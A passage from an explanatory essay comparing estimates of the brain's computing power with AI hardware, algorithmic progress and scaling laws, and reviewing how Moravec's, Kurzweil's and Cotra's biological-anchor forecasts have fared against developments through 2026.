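Professional players of the strategy game StarCraft also reach about 10 bits per second. Their fingers move very fast, but they have fewer keys to choose from than a typist does (The New York Times, 2024).

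"About 10" loosely summarises the results in the paper, which range from about 5 bits per second, for reacting to one of several signals in a laboratory, to between 30 and 50, for recognising objects. Speech averages 39 across 17 languages, although *From "um" to "yeah"* (2024) found only about 13 in spontaneous conversation. These differences are tiny compared with the gap between the information rates of behaviour and the senses. A cone cell, which detects light in the eye, can transmit about 270 bits per second, so the 6 million cones in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion. People therefore act on roughly one bit for every 100 million that these cones can transmit.

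A brain with a low rate of output may still compute a great deal. Deep Blue, the 1997 chess computer, typically chose from about 35 legal moves, so each choice carried about 5 bits. At three minutes per move, it produced about 0.03 bits per second, while its chips did the work of about 3 × 10^12 instructions per second. That is about 10^14 instructions per bit. A brain that performed 10^15 operations and produced 10 bits each second would have the same ratio. The match is a coincidence, but Deep Blue shows that a system can produce few bits because each one takes a great deal of computation.

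### What the ten bits leave out

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times that Zheng and Meister had left out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. Including them would give "a vastly higher bit rate", he said, though he found the argument about conscious tasks "pretty airtight". He later published this objection with a colleague, Andrew Pruszynski. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, summarise Sauerbrei and Pruszynski's view that unconscious control of movement involves most of the neurons in the central nervous system and carries most of a person's information.

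Zheng and Meister discuss unconscious processing mainly as a way of learning. They describe kittens raised among vertical stripes, whose visual systems adapted to seeing edges within a range of about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180. Learning this restriction takes only log2(180/40), or about 2 bits. This is a good reply to the claim that the brain unconsciously stores everything it sees. It doesn't answer Sauerbrei's objection, because keeping one's balance requires the brain to use new information continuously, whether or not it stores any.

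Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, uses a Rubik's cube to explain what the measure counts. It counts the solver's decision about which face to turn next. It does not count positioning the fingers, adjusting the grip or correcting the turn by touch, because these serve the same decision. Jiang adds that the existing measurements all come from people acting through ordinary bodies, so a faster stream of thought inside the brain remains possible. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, is more confident that thought itself is limited. He told *Scientific American* that conscious thought seems to have a natural speed limit, which engineers may be unable to bypass.

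The figure of 10 bits per second is therefore best understood as the rate at which people make deliberate choices. It can't replace the usual estimates of brain computation, which also cover seeing, balance and movement. But nobody could have predicted this rate from an estimate of 10^15 operations per second.

### Elephants, ravens and bees

Other animals allow a more direct test, because the methods used to estimate a figure for the human brain also work for theirs. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports 257 billion neurons in the brain of one adult male African elephant, three times the human average of 86 billion. If elephant neurons had as many synapses as human ones and fired as often, a synapse-based estimate of the elephant brain's power would be three times the human figure.

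| | African elephant | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the whole brain | 257 billion | 86 billion |
| Neurons in the cerebral cortex | 5.6 billion | 16.3 billion |
| Neurons per milligram of the cortex's grey matter | 3,661 | 21,450 |

Nearly all of the elephant's extra neurons are in the cerebellum, which contains 97.5% of the total. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues suggest that these neurons may process signals from the trunk or the very low-pitched sounds elephants use to communicate. Most are probably tiny cells with few inputs, like those in the human cerebellum, so counting synapses instead of neurons would probably favour the elephant less.

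Herculano-Houzel and colleagues conclude that the number of neurons in the cortex is a better guide to intelligence than the number in the whole brain. The elephant fits this idea, since its cortex weighs twice as much as a person's but has a third as many neurons. *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying Cortical Evolution in Mammals* reports that elephants have good long-term memory but are less able than chimpanzees to use tools or recognise themselves in a mirror. The long-finned pilot whale fits less well. In 2014 Heidi Mortensen and colleagues estimated that its neocortex has about 37 billion neurons, almost twice the human number, but nobody has shown that pilot whales are more intelligent than people.

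The number of cortical neurons also varies widely among people. *The uniqueness of the human brain* describes three studies in which the person with the most had at least roughly twice as many as the person with the fewest. In one, the counts ranged from 10 billion to 25 billion.

Animals with small brains can also do well on cognitive tests. A raven's brain weighs about 14 grams and has about 2 billion neurons. In 2020 Simone Pika and colleagues gave eight young ravens a set of tests adapted from one for apes, covering quantities, cause and effect, communication and learning from others. By four months old, the ravens did about as well as adult chimpanzees and orangutans on most of the tests, though not on spatial memory. A honeybee has only about a million neurons. In 2001 Martin Giurfa and colleagues trained bees to fly towards whichever of two colours matched one they had just seen. The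 bees could then match patterns in the same way, and bees trained on smells could match colours, so they had learned something more general than a particular colour or smell.

But brain size is still relevant. *Aging*, a review of research on elephants, reports that species with larger brains are better on average at processing complex information. Among monkeys and apes, absolute brain size predicts performance across many laboratory tasks better than brain size relative to body size does. Primates have similarly organised brains, so a difference in the number of neurons is more likely to matter among them than between a primate and an elephant. Even among primates, the link between brain size and performance is a tendency across species, with many exceptions.

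### Brain volume and test scores among people

People's brains are more alike than those of different species, so they allow an even fairer comparison. Many researchers have scanned people's brains and given the same people intelligence tests:

| Researchers | Year | People | Correlation between brain volume and test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael McDaniel | 2005 | 1,530, in 37 samples | 0.33 |
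| Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues | 2015 | More than 8,000, in 88 studies | 0.24 |
| Gideon Nave and colleagues | 2019 | 13,608, in one study | 0.19 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that brain volume predicted the score perfectly, and 0 would mean that it didn't help predict the score at all. Pietschnig and colleagues found that studies with strong correlations were more likely to be published, which helps explain why McDaniel's figure is higher. Nave and colleagues avoided this problem by publishing their analysis plan in advance and using one large sample of British volunteers.

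The relationship between brain volume and IQ scores is real but weak. At a correlation of 0.24, brain volume accounts for about 6% of the variation in scores, and at 0.19 about 4%, because the share is the square of the correlation. IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, so we would expect someone whose brain is one standard deviation larger than average to score about 3 or 4 points above average. Men's brains are about 10% larger than women's on average, yet men and women have nearly the same average scores on intelligence tests.

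Brain volume is only a rough substitute for operations per second, and a larger brain may have a different density of neurons or synapses. But estimates of operations per second usually depend on counts of neurons or synapses too, so they are unlikely to predict an individual's test score much better than volume does.

### The same hardware, different software

A computer allows a cleaner experiment, because we can change the program and nothing else. Suppose a laptop has to alphabetize a million names. A simple method, which inserts each name into its place in a growing list, makes about 250 billion comparisons. Another method, which sorts small groups and then merges them, makes about 20 million. The laptop's rating in operations per second is the same either way, but the second method needs over 10,000 times fewer comparisons.

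Language models show this even more clearly. A model starts with random weights and produces gibberish, but after training it may be able to write working software. Training changes the values of the weights, not how many there are, so the model performs the same number of operations per word before and after, and the amount of compute it uses to run doesn't indicate whether it is useless or expert.

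Training compute is a better guide to capability, but two models trained with the same amount can still differ greatly. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, compares GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025. OpenAI trained both with about the same amount of compute, but the newer model does far better on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, because developers had found better ways to use that compute.

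### How fast the compute needed for a fixed result falls

Researchers can measure this kind of progress by how much less training compute a model needs to reach the same ability, or by how much more able a model becomes with the same compute (*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, 2025). Most published figures use the first method.

Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* examined 231 models and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved roughly every 8 months, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 14 months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the central estimate more exactly as 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold reduction each year. It also cites a halving time of 9 months for image recognition.

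More recent estimates are mostly higher. In February 2026, Epoch AI published a best guess of about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate lies between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* puts the rate still higher for models that catch up with a level of ability that others have already reached. These rates soon lead to very different results. Suppose some ability takes 10^24 FLOP of training today:

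| Reduction per year | Halving time | Training compute needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7-fold | 8.4 months | 5 × 10^22 FLOP |
| 10-fold | 3.6 months | 10^21 FLOP |
| 60-fold | 2 months | 5 × 10^18 FLOP |

The uncertainty comes largely from having few models to compare. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. The gap probably reflects the two companies' different methods and priorities. Treating it as a monthly trend would imply that efficiency improves 5^12-fold, or about 240-million-fold, a year.

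Another difficulty is that a new model can learn from an old one. In distillation, developers train a small model to imitate the answers of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with only 3% of its training compute. But the larger model had to exist first, and estimates usually include only the small model's compute. Distillation can greatly reduce the compute needed for an existing ability without making any new ability possible.

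The cost of running models is also falling, and running a model is closer to what the brain estimates describe. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming fell 5- to 10-fold a year. After allowing for competition between companies and cheaper hardware, it attributed about a threefold fall each year to better algorithms.

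These results make a fixed threshold such as 10^15 FLOP/s hard to interpret. If software gets even three times as efficient each year, then after five years the same result takes about 1/240 as many operations. We can therefore infer little about a system's ability from the number of operations unless we also know which methods its developers used.

### When more compute does make a better model

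The measure works much better when developers keep the design and the training method the same. Language models learn to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. Researchers measure how well a model does this by its loss, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss is better, and a model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0.

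A scaling law is a formula for how the loss falls as training grows. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula based on the size of the model and the amount of text. If developers balance the two as well as possible, the formula becomes approximately

*L* = 1.69 + 0.45 × (*C* / 10^22)^−0.154,

where *L* is the loss and *C* is the training compute in FLOP. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The other part roughly halves each time compute grows a hundredfold:

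| Training compute (FLOP) | Part that compute can reduce | Total loss | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 0.91 | 2.60 | 7% |
| 10^22 | 0.45 | 2.14 | 12% |
| 10^24 | 0.22 | 1.91 | 15% |
| 10^26 | 0.11 | 1.80 | 17% |

Other researchers reanalysed the same data in 2024 and got somewhat different constants, but a curve of the same general shape. Such curves can accurately predict the loss of models trained with far more compute than those used to fit them. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of its training compute.

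A model has to learn a great deal to achieve the small gains in the last column. Common words and spelling are easy to predict, but to do better on the remaining tokens, a model may have to follow an argument, recall a fact or work out a sum. This is why a slightly lower loss often comes with much better results on tests.

Running compute rises with training compute. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing model size and the amount of training text in equal proportion. With a hundred times as much training compute, a model should therefore be about ten times as large, and it would perform about ten times as many operations per token. Within one family of models trained this way, the model that performs more operations per token is usually more capable.

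More compute also helps researchers find better methods. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* found that some of the improvements behind modern language models help little at small scale, or even make small models worse. Researchers with only small computers might have tried these ideas and rejected them. Defenders of the estimates can therefore argue that compute and software are not really separate.

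### The limits of scaling laws

A scaling law applies only to the design and training method that produced it. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, with LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a fairly poor loss, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. They estimate that the gap was about 77 times at the amounts of compute developers used in 2017. Adding compute therefore improves a Transformer faster than it improves an LSTM.

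Language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, according to one study's estimate. Gundlach and colleagues later tested many of the changes on small models and, with figures from other research, could account for less than a hundredfold gain at that scale. When they extrapolated to the 2023 level of the general trend in compute among notable models, they got 3,360-fold. Most of this came from the switch to Transformers, and a smaller part came from a better balance between model size and the amount of text. Both changes help large models more than small ones.

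Gundlach and colleagues' largest test models had fewer than 30 million weights, far fewer than the models they drew conclusions about. Epoch AI points out that this requires extrapolating by a factor of about 100,000, and that the experiments did not test improvements in data or in later stages of training. The share of progress that came from Transformers is therefore uncertain. The widening gap between the two designs is better supported, because they observed it directly over the range they tested.

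Developers have also improved models in ways that a formula for initial training does not cover. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released several months earlier. OpenAI had instead put more effort into post-training, the stage in which a model that can already predict text learns to solve problems and follow instructions. Ranking the two models by training compute would put GPT-4.5 first.

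Reasoning models are another example. During post-training, they learn to write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. Epoch AI estimates that on some science and mathematics tests, early reasoning models performed as well as ordinary models trained with about ten times as much compute. But they also used much more computation for each answer. A fair comparison with an ordinary model would need to account for both training compute and how long the model may work on each problem.

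Operations per second can be a poor measure even of how much useful work computer chips can do. Epoch AI's *Publications* page lists a November 2026 finding that the world's capacity to run AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic had grown only 2.6-fold. The number of agents that chips can serve also depends on how fast the chips move data and how good their software is.

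Scaling laws also predict an average over a lot of text, and two models with the same average can have different strengths. In September 2026, for instance, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Epoch AI's mathematics ranking but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering.

### When the number is informative

Operations per second is most informative when we compare two machines that run the same program. A weather model limited by arithmetic finishes sooner on a faster computer. Extra speed can also improve the quality of the result. Doubling the speed of a chess program has typically raised its rating by roughly 50 to 70 points, which means it would score a little under 60% against its slower version. The gain shrinks when the program is already very strong, but it is still easy to predict that more speed will help.

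Comparing models with the same design and training method is nearly as reliable. To compare different designs, we also need to know how efficiently each uses its operations, which can change several-fold within a year. Compute figures can still help when the difference is enormous. For example, no known method could train a modern language model with the 10^10 FLOP that an image classifier uses to label one picture, so we can rule this out without knowing anything else about the software.

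A person and a machine differ in design, training and the tasks they do well, so a single figure is least useful for comparing them. We could instead ask how much computing a program needs to match a person at one task. A program needs only 0.005 operations per second to match a person at ten-digit multiplication. The image classifier just mentioned, Carlsmith's example, needs 10^11 to label ten photographs a second, or 20 trillion times as many. Deep Blue needed the equivalent of 3 × 10^12 instructions per second to match the world chess champion in 1997, and later programs have played better with far less computing.

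## Has hardware on the scale of the estimates produced machines equal to the brain?

Moravec and Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power mainly to predict when machines would match it. Such a forecast combines a brain estimate with a trend in the price of computing, and assumes that suitable software will arrive at about the same time as the hardware. Computers have now reached many of the estimates, so we can compare the forecasts with what happened.

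If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, a tenfold error in the brain estimate moves the projected date of brain-scale hardware by only about seven years. Carlsmith's mechanistic range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s still spans about 27 years of progress at that pace.

### Moravec and the price of computing

In the early 1970s Moravec was working on computer vision and found his laboratory's mainframe far too slow for real-time three-dimensional vision. His adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, thought existing computers were already fast enough for human-level AI and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that McCarthy jokingly put the number needed at "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins".

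The evidence so far favors Moravec. AI researchers' computers at the time performed about a million instructions per second. Such a machine would need around three billion years to perform the roughly 10^23 operations OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. Someone might still discover a method that proves McCarthy right, but no known method comes close.

Moravec changed his forecasts several times as his brain estimate rose and his hopes of funding fell:

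| When he made the forecast | Brain estimate (operations per second) | Machine he had in mind | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | A million linked microprocessors, built for a few billion dollars | About 1984 |
| Late 1970s | 10^12 | A supercomputer | About 2000 |
| Mid-1980s | 10^13 | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 10^14 | A $1,000 computer | 2020s, or about 2030 |

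The last increase came from his switch to scaling by volume, which he made because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

Moravec also argued in his 1998 paper that AI improves at the pace at which researchers get faster computers. He cited thirty years of robot vision as evidence. At 1 MIPS a program could track a white line, at 10 MIPS it could follow a patch of grey in a moving image, and at 100 MIPS it could follow a road. Similarly, programs that read printed text relied on handwritten rules at 10 MIPS, but could learn unusual typefaces from examples at over 100 MIPS. These cases show that extra speed let researchers use methods that had been impractical, but they don't show that this would continue up to human abilities.

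Moravec chose $1,000 as the threshold because he thought nobody would use a twenty-million-dollar supercomputer to imitate one person when millions of real people were available. He expected companies to train robots' software on much larger machines, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the robots' own computers, and then copy the results. AI companies now work similarly, but he greatly underestimated the size of the training machines. A training run of 5 × 10^26 operations that lasts 100 days needs about 6 × 10^19 operations per second, or 600,000 times his estimate for the brain. Companies will pay for this because millions of people can use the trained model.

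### Kurzweil's dates

In 2001 Kurzweil put the capacity of one brain at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second and forecast that $1,000 would buy that much computing by 2023. In his 2005 book, he predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, a judge holds typed conversations with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He expected a "singularity", a profound and disruptive transformation of human capability, in 2045.

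AI Impacts reconstructs the calculation behind Kurzweil's date of 2045. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10^17 cps in the early 2030s, when the world would be spending $10^12 a year on computing. That would buy a billion $1,000 machines a year, with a total of 10^26 cps, his estimate for all living human brains combined. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy 10^26 cps, so each year's new hardware would have a billion times humanity's computing power. AI Impacts objects that Kurzweil gives no clear reason for waiting until then. If matching humanity's computing power is enough to transform society, the transformation could come in the early 2030s.

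Kurzweil's predicted date for a machine passing the Turing test is holding up well. In 2025 the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges mistook GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of five-minute conversations when it was instructed to play a particular character. Kurzweil's bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor requires a harder test, in which each judge interviews each candidate for two hours.

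### Would the software arrive in time?

Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that the software of intelligence was "even more critical" than the hardware, and he expected to get it by studying the brain. He argued that because brain scanners were doubling their resolution every year, researchers' understanding of the brain would grow exponentially too. AI Impacts notes that he never compared the speed of this progress with that of hardware, so his argument leaves open whether the software would arrive by the time the hardware did.

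Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves disputed this part of the forecast in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). They argued that nobody could write human-level software without first understanding human cognition in detail. They also argued that this understanding would not grow exponentially, because the more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to make further progress. They called this the "complexity brake".

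Kurzweil replied in *Don't Underestimate the Singularity* (2011) that software had improved very quickly too. One planning problem could be solved about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000. He also argued that the brain is less complicated than it looks, because the cortex repeats similar patterns of connections many times.

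The biologist PZ Myers had objected to a related argument a year earlier, in *Ray Kurzweil does not understand the brain* (2010). Kurzweil had said that the human genome holds about 800 million bytes and estimated that it would compress to about 50 million. If half of that described the brain, its design would take 25 million bytes, or roughly a million lines of code. Myers answered that the genome specifies proteins and is not a program for the brain. The brain develops through interactions among those proteins, among cells, and with the body's surroundings, and someone who had only the genome would have to work out all of these. Kurzweil responded that he had never proposed to derive the brain from the genome, and had used it only to set an upper limit on the design information a brain starts with.

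Judging by language models, Kurzweil and Myers were each partly right. A programmer can write the code that defines and trains a simple language model in several hundred lines, so the starting design of a capable system can be very short, as Kurzweil argued. But the finished model's abilities are stored in billions of weights, which are learned from an enormous amount of text. The length of the initial description is therefore a poor guide to how much experience and computing it takes to produce a working mind, which is close to Myers's point.

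Allen and Greaves were right that neuroscience would not quickly supply the software, but wrong to assume that engineers needed neuroscience to build it. Developers built today's models without first working out how people think, and they still understand only part of how those models work. Kurzweil made a similar mistake by expecting the software to come mainly from studying the brain.

### Biological anchors

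Moravec and Kurzweil compared computers with a finished brain and did not estimate how much computing it would take to train a machine. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate this in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). She asked when a company could afford to train a "transformative" model, meaning one whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

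Her main calculation starts from Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain. She guessed that a machine would be about ten times less efficient, so it would need 10^16 FLOP for each "subjective second", the time in which it handles as much information as a person does in one second. Existing neural networks performed a fairly steady number of operations per weight, which at human speed implied a model with about 3 × 10^14 weights, close to the number of synapses in a brain.

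She then needed the length of training. Larger models need more examples, and an example may be short or long depending on the skill. Cotra called this length the "horizon": how long a model has to act before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. When a model predicts the next word, the feedback is immediate. A model that runs a company might need months or years of results. Multiplying the three quantities gives

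FLOP per subjective second × seconds per example × number of examples = training compute.

For tasks with a horizon of about eight hours, or 30,000 seconds, and 10^14 examples, this is

10^16 × (3 × 10^4) × 10^14 = 3 × 10^34 FLOP.

Cotra considered horizons from one second to several years plausible, and called this her biggest source of uncertainty. She also used three other comparisons with biology. Epoch AI summarises the results, in which the weight is the probability she gave to each "anchor":

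| Anchor | Comparison | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | All the computing a brain does from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-sized model, examples of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | One weight for each of the genome's 750 million bytes, examples lasting years | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain-sized model, examples of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
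| Neural network, long horizon | Brain-sized model, examples of 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All the computing done by animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

She kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that all six figures were far too low.

The evolution anchor depends mostly on estimates for worms. Cotra assumed that an average of 10^21 animals were alive at any time, each with about the computing power of a nematode worm, 10^4 FLOP/s. Over 10^16 seconds of evolution, that comes to 10^41 FLOP.

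The lifetime anchor is the closest to the older forecasts. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, performs 10^24 FLOP. Cotra thought this was much too low for a machine and raised it about a thousandfold, with a long tail of higher values. GPT-3 had already trained on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of text, and the game-playing program AlphaStar on 10,000 lifetimes of experience. Babies also start with useful tendencies from evolution, which machines would have to acquire another way. Cotra gave even the raised figure little weight, because companies would soon be able to afford a training run of that size, and if AI were that close to transforming the economy, she would have expected it to be earning far more already.

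To estimate when transformative AI would become affordable, Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years, and that the price of computing would halve about every two and a half years. She also assumed that, after 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP. The model gave about an 8% chance that transformative AI would be affordable before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Cotra rounded her median to 2050.

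### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), using imaginary conversations with earlier forecasters, beginning with Moravec. He argues that to predict when human-level AI will arrive, we need to know how much computing power will be available, how quickly knowledge of AI will grow, and how much computing power AI needs at each level of knowledge. He says Moravec had a good graph of available computing power but almost nothing on the other two.

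Yudkowsky's main argument is that machines will use computation very differently from brains. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. We can see that such a prediction would be absurd because we know how differently brains and chips use energy. We know much less about how brains use computation, and Yudkowsky thinks comparing their FLOP/s seems reasonable only because of this ignorance.

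Yudkowsky points out that a neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so a brain has to do an enormous number of things at once to recognise a face quickly. A chip performs billions of steps a second, one after another. It can carry out 1,000 parallel steps by taking them in turn, but 1,000 slow processors can't always do the work of one fast one, because some steps depend on the results of others. Chips are also far more precise than neurons. He concludes that a skilled designer could build a mind equal to a person's with fewer operations per second than a brain uses.

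The comparison with watts is weak because the same program needs far less energy on a new chip than on an old one, but about the same number of operations on both. Operations are therefore more closely tied to a task's difficulty than watts are. But the number of operations also depends on the program, and software has improved so quickly that the operations needed for a fixed result have fallen several-fold a year, so Yudkowsky's point about changing knowledge still holds.

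Defenders also reply that Cotra never claimed that machines would have to work like brains. As Epoch AI explains, training one enormous model is a brute-force route to AI, so the date when it becomes affordable can serve as a rough upper limit on when AI will arrive. If somebody finds a cheaper route, AI will arrive sooner. Yudkowsky answered that even a rough upper limit requires the brute-force method to work. He suspected that GPT models would stop improving with size at about the level one might expect of GPT-4. Models have since gone far beyond GPT-4, though developers have added other kinds of training to text prediction.

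Cotra's adjustments also relied on Paul Christiano's investigation of how well human inventions match their biological counterparts. Cotra reports that the inventions tended to use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy to run and cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to manufacture. If such gaps were similar across many technologies, we could learn something useful about AI from a biological figure. But the investigation was brief, and each range spans a factor of 100.

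### What the people involved concluded later

In December 2025, in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky complained that Open Philanthropy had treated Cotra's thirty-year median as its standard view and let it influence funding. One commenter agreed that about thirty years was a fair summary of the organisation's view in 2020, but doubted that this view had made much difference to its technical grants. The commenter also considered Cotra's method a bad way to forecast AI, but better than any other that people had tried.

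In February 2026, the writer Scott Alexander published the most detailed reassessment, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, on Astral Codex Ten. He thinks Cotra was right that progress would come mainly from more computing power and that people could measure it. He thinks her date was too late because she badly underestimated how fast algorithms would improve. She expected compute to become about 30% more effective each year, but Epoch AI's data showed it becoming three times as effective. The amount of compute also grew somewhat faster than she expected. Together, these differences made "effective compute" grow 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold.

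A simplified version of Cotra's calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a transformative model needs 10^34 FLOP with 2020 methods, and the largest language model of 2020 used 10^23, which leaves a gap of 10^11. Growth of 3.6-fold a year closes the gap in about 20 years, by 2040, and growth of 10.7-fold a year closes it in about 11, by 2031. Cotra's own date was later than 2040 because she expected growth to slow. The analyst John Crox got a similar result in 2025, when putting Epoch AI's figures into an updated version of the model by the researcher Tom Davidson moved the date from 2043 to 2030.

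Cotra had warned readers about this weakness, writing that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a study of six image classifiers, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 program halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate because she expected progress on a broad goal to be harder than progress on a narrow test. Later research found instead that efficiency improved faster on hard tasks than on old ones where researchers had already made the easy gains.

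Yudkowsky argued that AI would come well before 2050 because researchers would find a new approach if the existing one proved too slow. Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) notes that Yudkowsky once offered even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously. As of early 2026, Alexander thought Yudkowsky was basically right about the timing, but that the new approach had not appeared because the existing one had paid off first. He did not count models that reason at length before answering as a new approach, because he considered the change too small.

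Cotra has also moved towards earlier dates, though her latest evidence comes from tests of AI systems rather than from brains. She now works at METR, which measures the length of software tasks that a model can complete about half the time, based on how long they take a human expert. In January 2026 the best model managed tasks of about five hours, and she expected 24 hours by the end of the year. In February a new model reached about 12 hours. In March she raised her end-of-year forecast to more than 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The measurement is rough, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours for the February model. But researchers who can test a model's abilities directly have much less need to infer them from a brain estimate.

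### Has the hardware arrived?

By Moravec's measure, machines equal to the brain already exist. Nvidia's RTX 5080, a graphics card that went on sale in January 2025 for $999, can perform over 10^14 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Adjusted for inflation, $1,000 in 1998 was worth almost $2,000 by then, enough to buy the card and the rest of a basic computer.

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
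| Moravec: 10^14 operations per second for $1,000 in the 2020s | Graphics cards reached this by 2025 |
| Kurzweil (2001): 2 × 10^16 for $1,000 in 2023 | In 2025, $1,000 bought about 200 times less |
| Kurzweil (2005): 10^17 for $1,000 in the early 2030s | Needs a thousandfold improvement on 2025 |

If we use Kurzweil's later brain estimate of 10^14 instead, the hardware he required arrived at almost the same time as Moravec's. The progress he projected for the following decades looks much too fast. The V100 offered about 10^10 operations per second per dollar in 2020, and the RTX 5080 offered about 10^11 in 2025. At that rate, another thousandfold improvement would take fifteen years.

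The RTX 5080 graphics card has about 16,000 megabytes of memory, over 6,000 times less than the 100 million megabytes Moravec thought a machine equal to the brain would need. Such chips have much more speed per unit of memory than the computers Moravec studied had, so his rule linking speed and memory no longer holds.

Companies that run large models use more expensive chips. Nvidia's chief executive put the price of its B200 at $30,000 to $40,000 in 2024. The chip performs a few times 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision, more than the 10^15 that Carlsmith thought was probably enough to match a brain.

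Training runs have passed the brain estimates by a much wider margin. The last column compares them with the 10^24 FLOP that a brain would perform by age 32 at 10^15 FLOP/s:

| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Equivalent in human lifetimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 10^23 | 0.1 |
| PaLM | 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 150 |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 500 |

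These figures are estimates because most companies no longer publish them, and Epoch AI marks the one for Claude Opus 4 as speculative. By Epoch AI's estimates, the first model that took more than 10^26 FLOP to train was Grok 3, in February 2025. As of July 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4's training run as the largest known.

Training Grok 4 took more than 10^26 FLOP, which is what a brain would perform in 32 years at 10^17 FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's range. So if a machine could learn as efficiently as a child, developers would have had enough compute to train it by 2025 at the latest.

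Training runs remain further from Cotra's other anchors. If algorithms improved threefold a year from 2020 to 2025, matching Grok 4's training with 2020 methods would have taken about 10^29 FLOP. That is more than her lifetime anchor but about a thousandth of her short-horizon anchor.

Running a trained model may take less computing than estimates for the brain suggest. A model that used 100 billion weights for each token and wrote 50 tokens per second would perform 10^13 FLOP/s, at two operations per weight. That is a hundredth of Carlsmith's central figure. Companies rarely publish the sizes of their best models, so the true figure could be several times higher or lower. Machines seem to need much more computing than people to learn, but perhaps less to use what they have learned. This is good evidence for Yudkowsky's claim that machines and brains use computation differently.

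### What the machines can and can't do

If passing the brain estimates had produced machines equal to people, we would expect them to do about as well as people at most things. Their abilities in late 2026 are much more uneven. Very few people, if any, could match OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at mathematics. It scored 97.6% on the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a test that challenges professional mathematicians, as Latent Space reported. It had already helped to solve long-standing open problems, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement.

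Models do less well at open-ended research and long projects. In March 2026 Cotra judged that AI systems were still worse than human researchers at research judgement and creativity. They were also unreliable. METR's tests included 19 software tasks that it estimated would take a person more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, solved 14 of them at least once in six attempts, but only four every time. Later models may have narrowed these gaps.

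Models that can solve research-level mathematics still make mistakes on visual tasks that people find easy, such as counting overlapping shapes.

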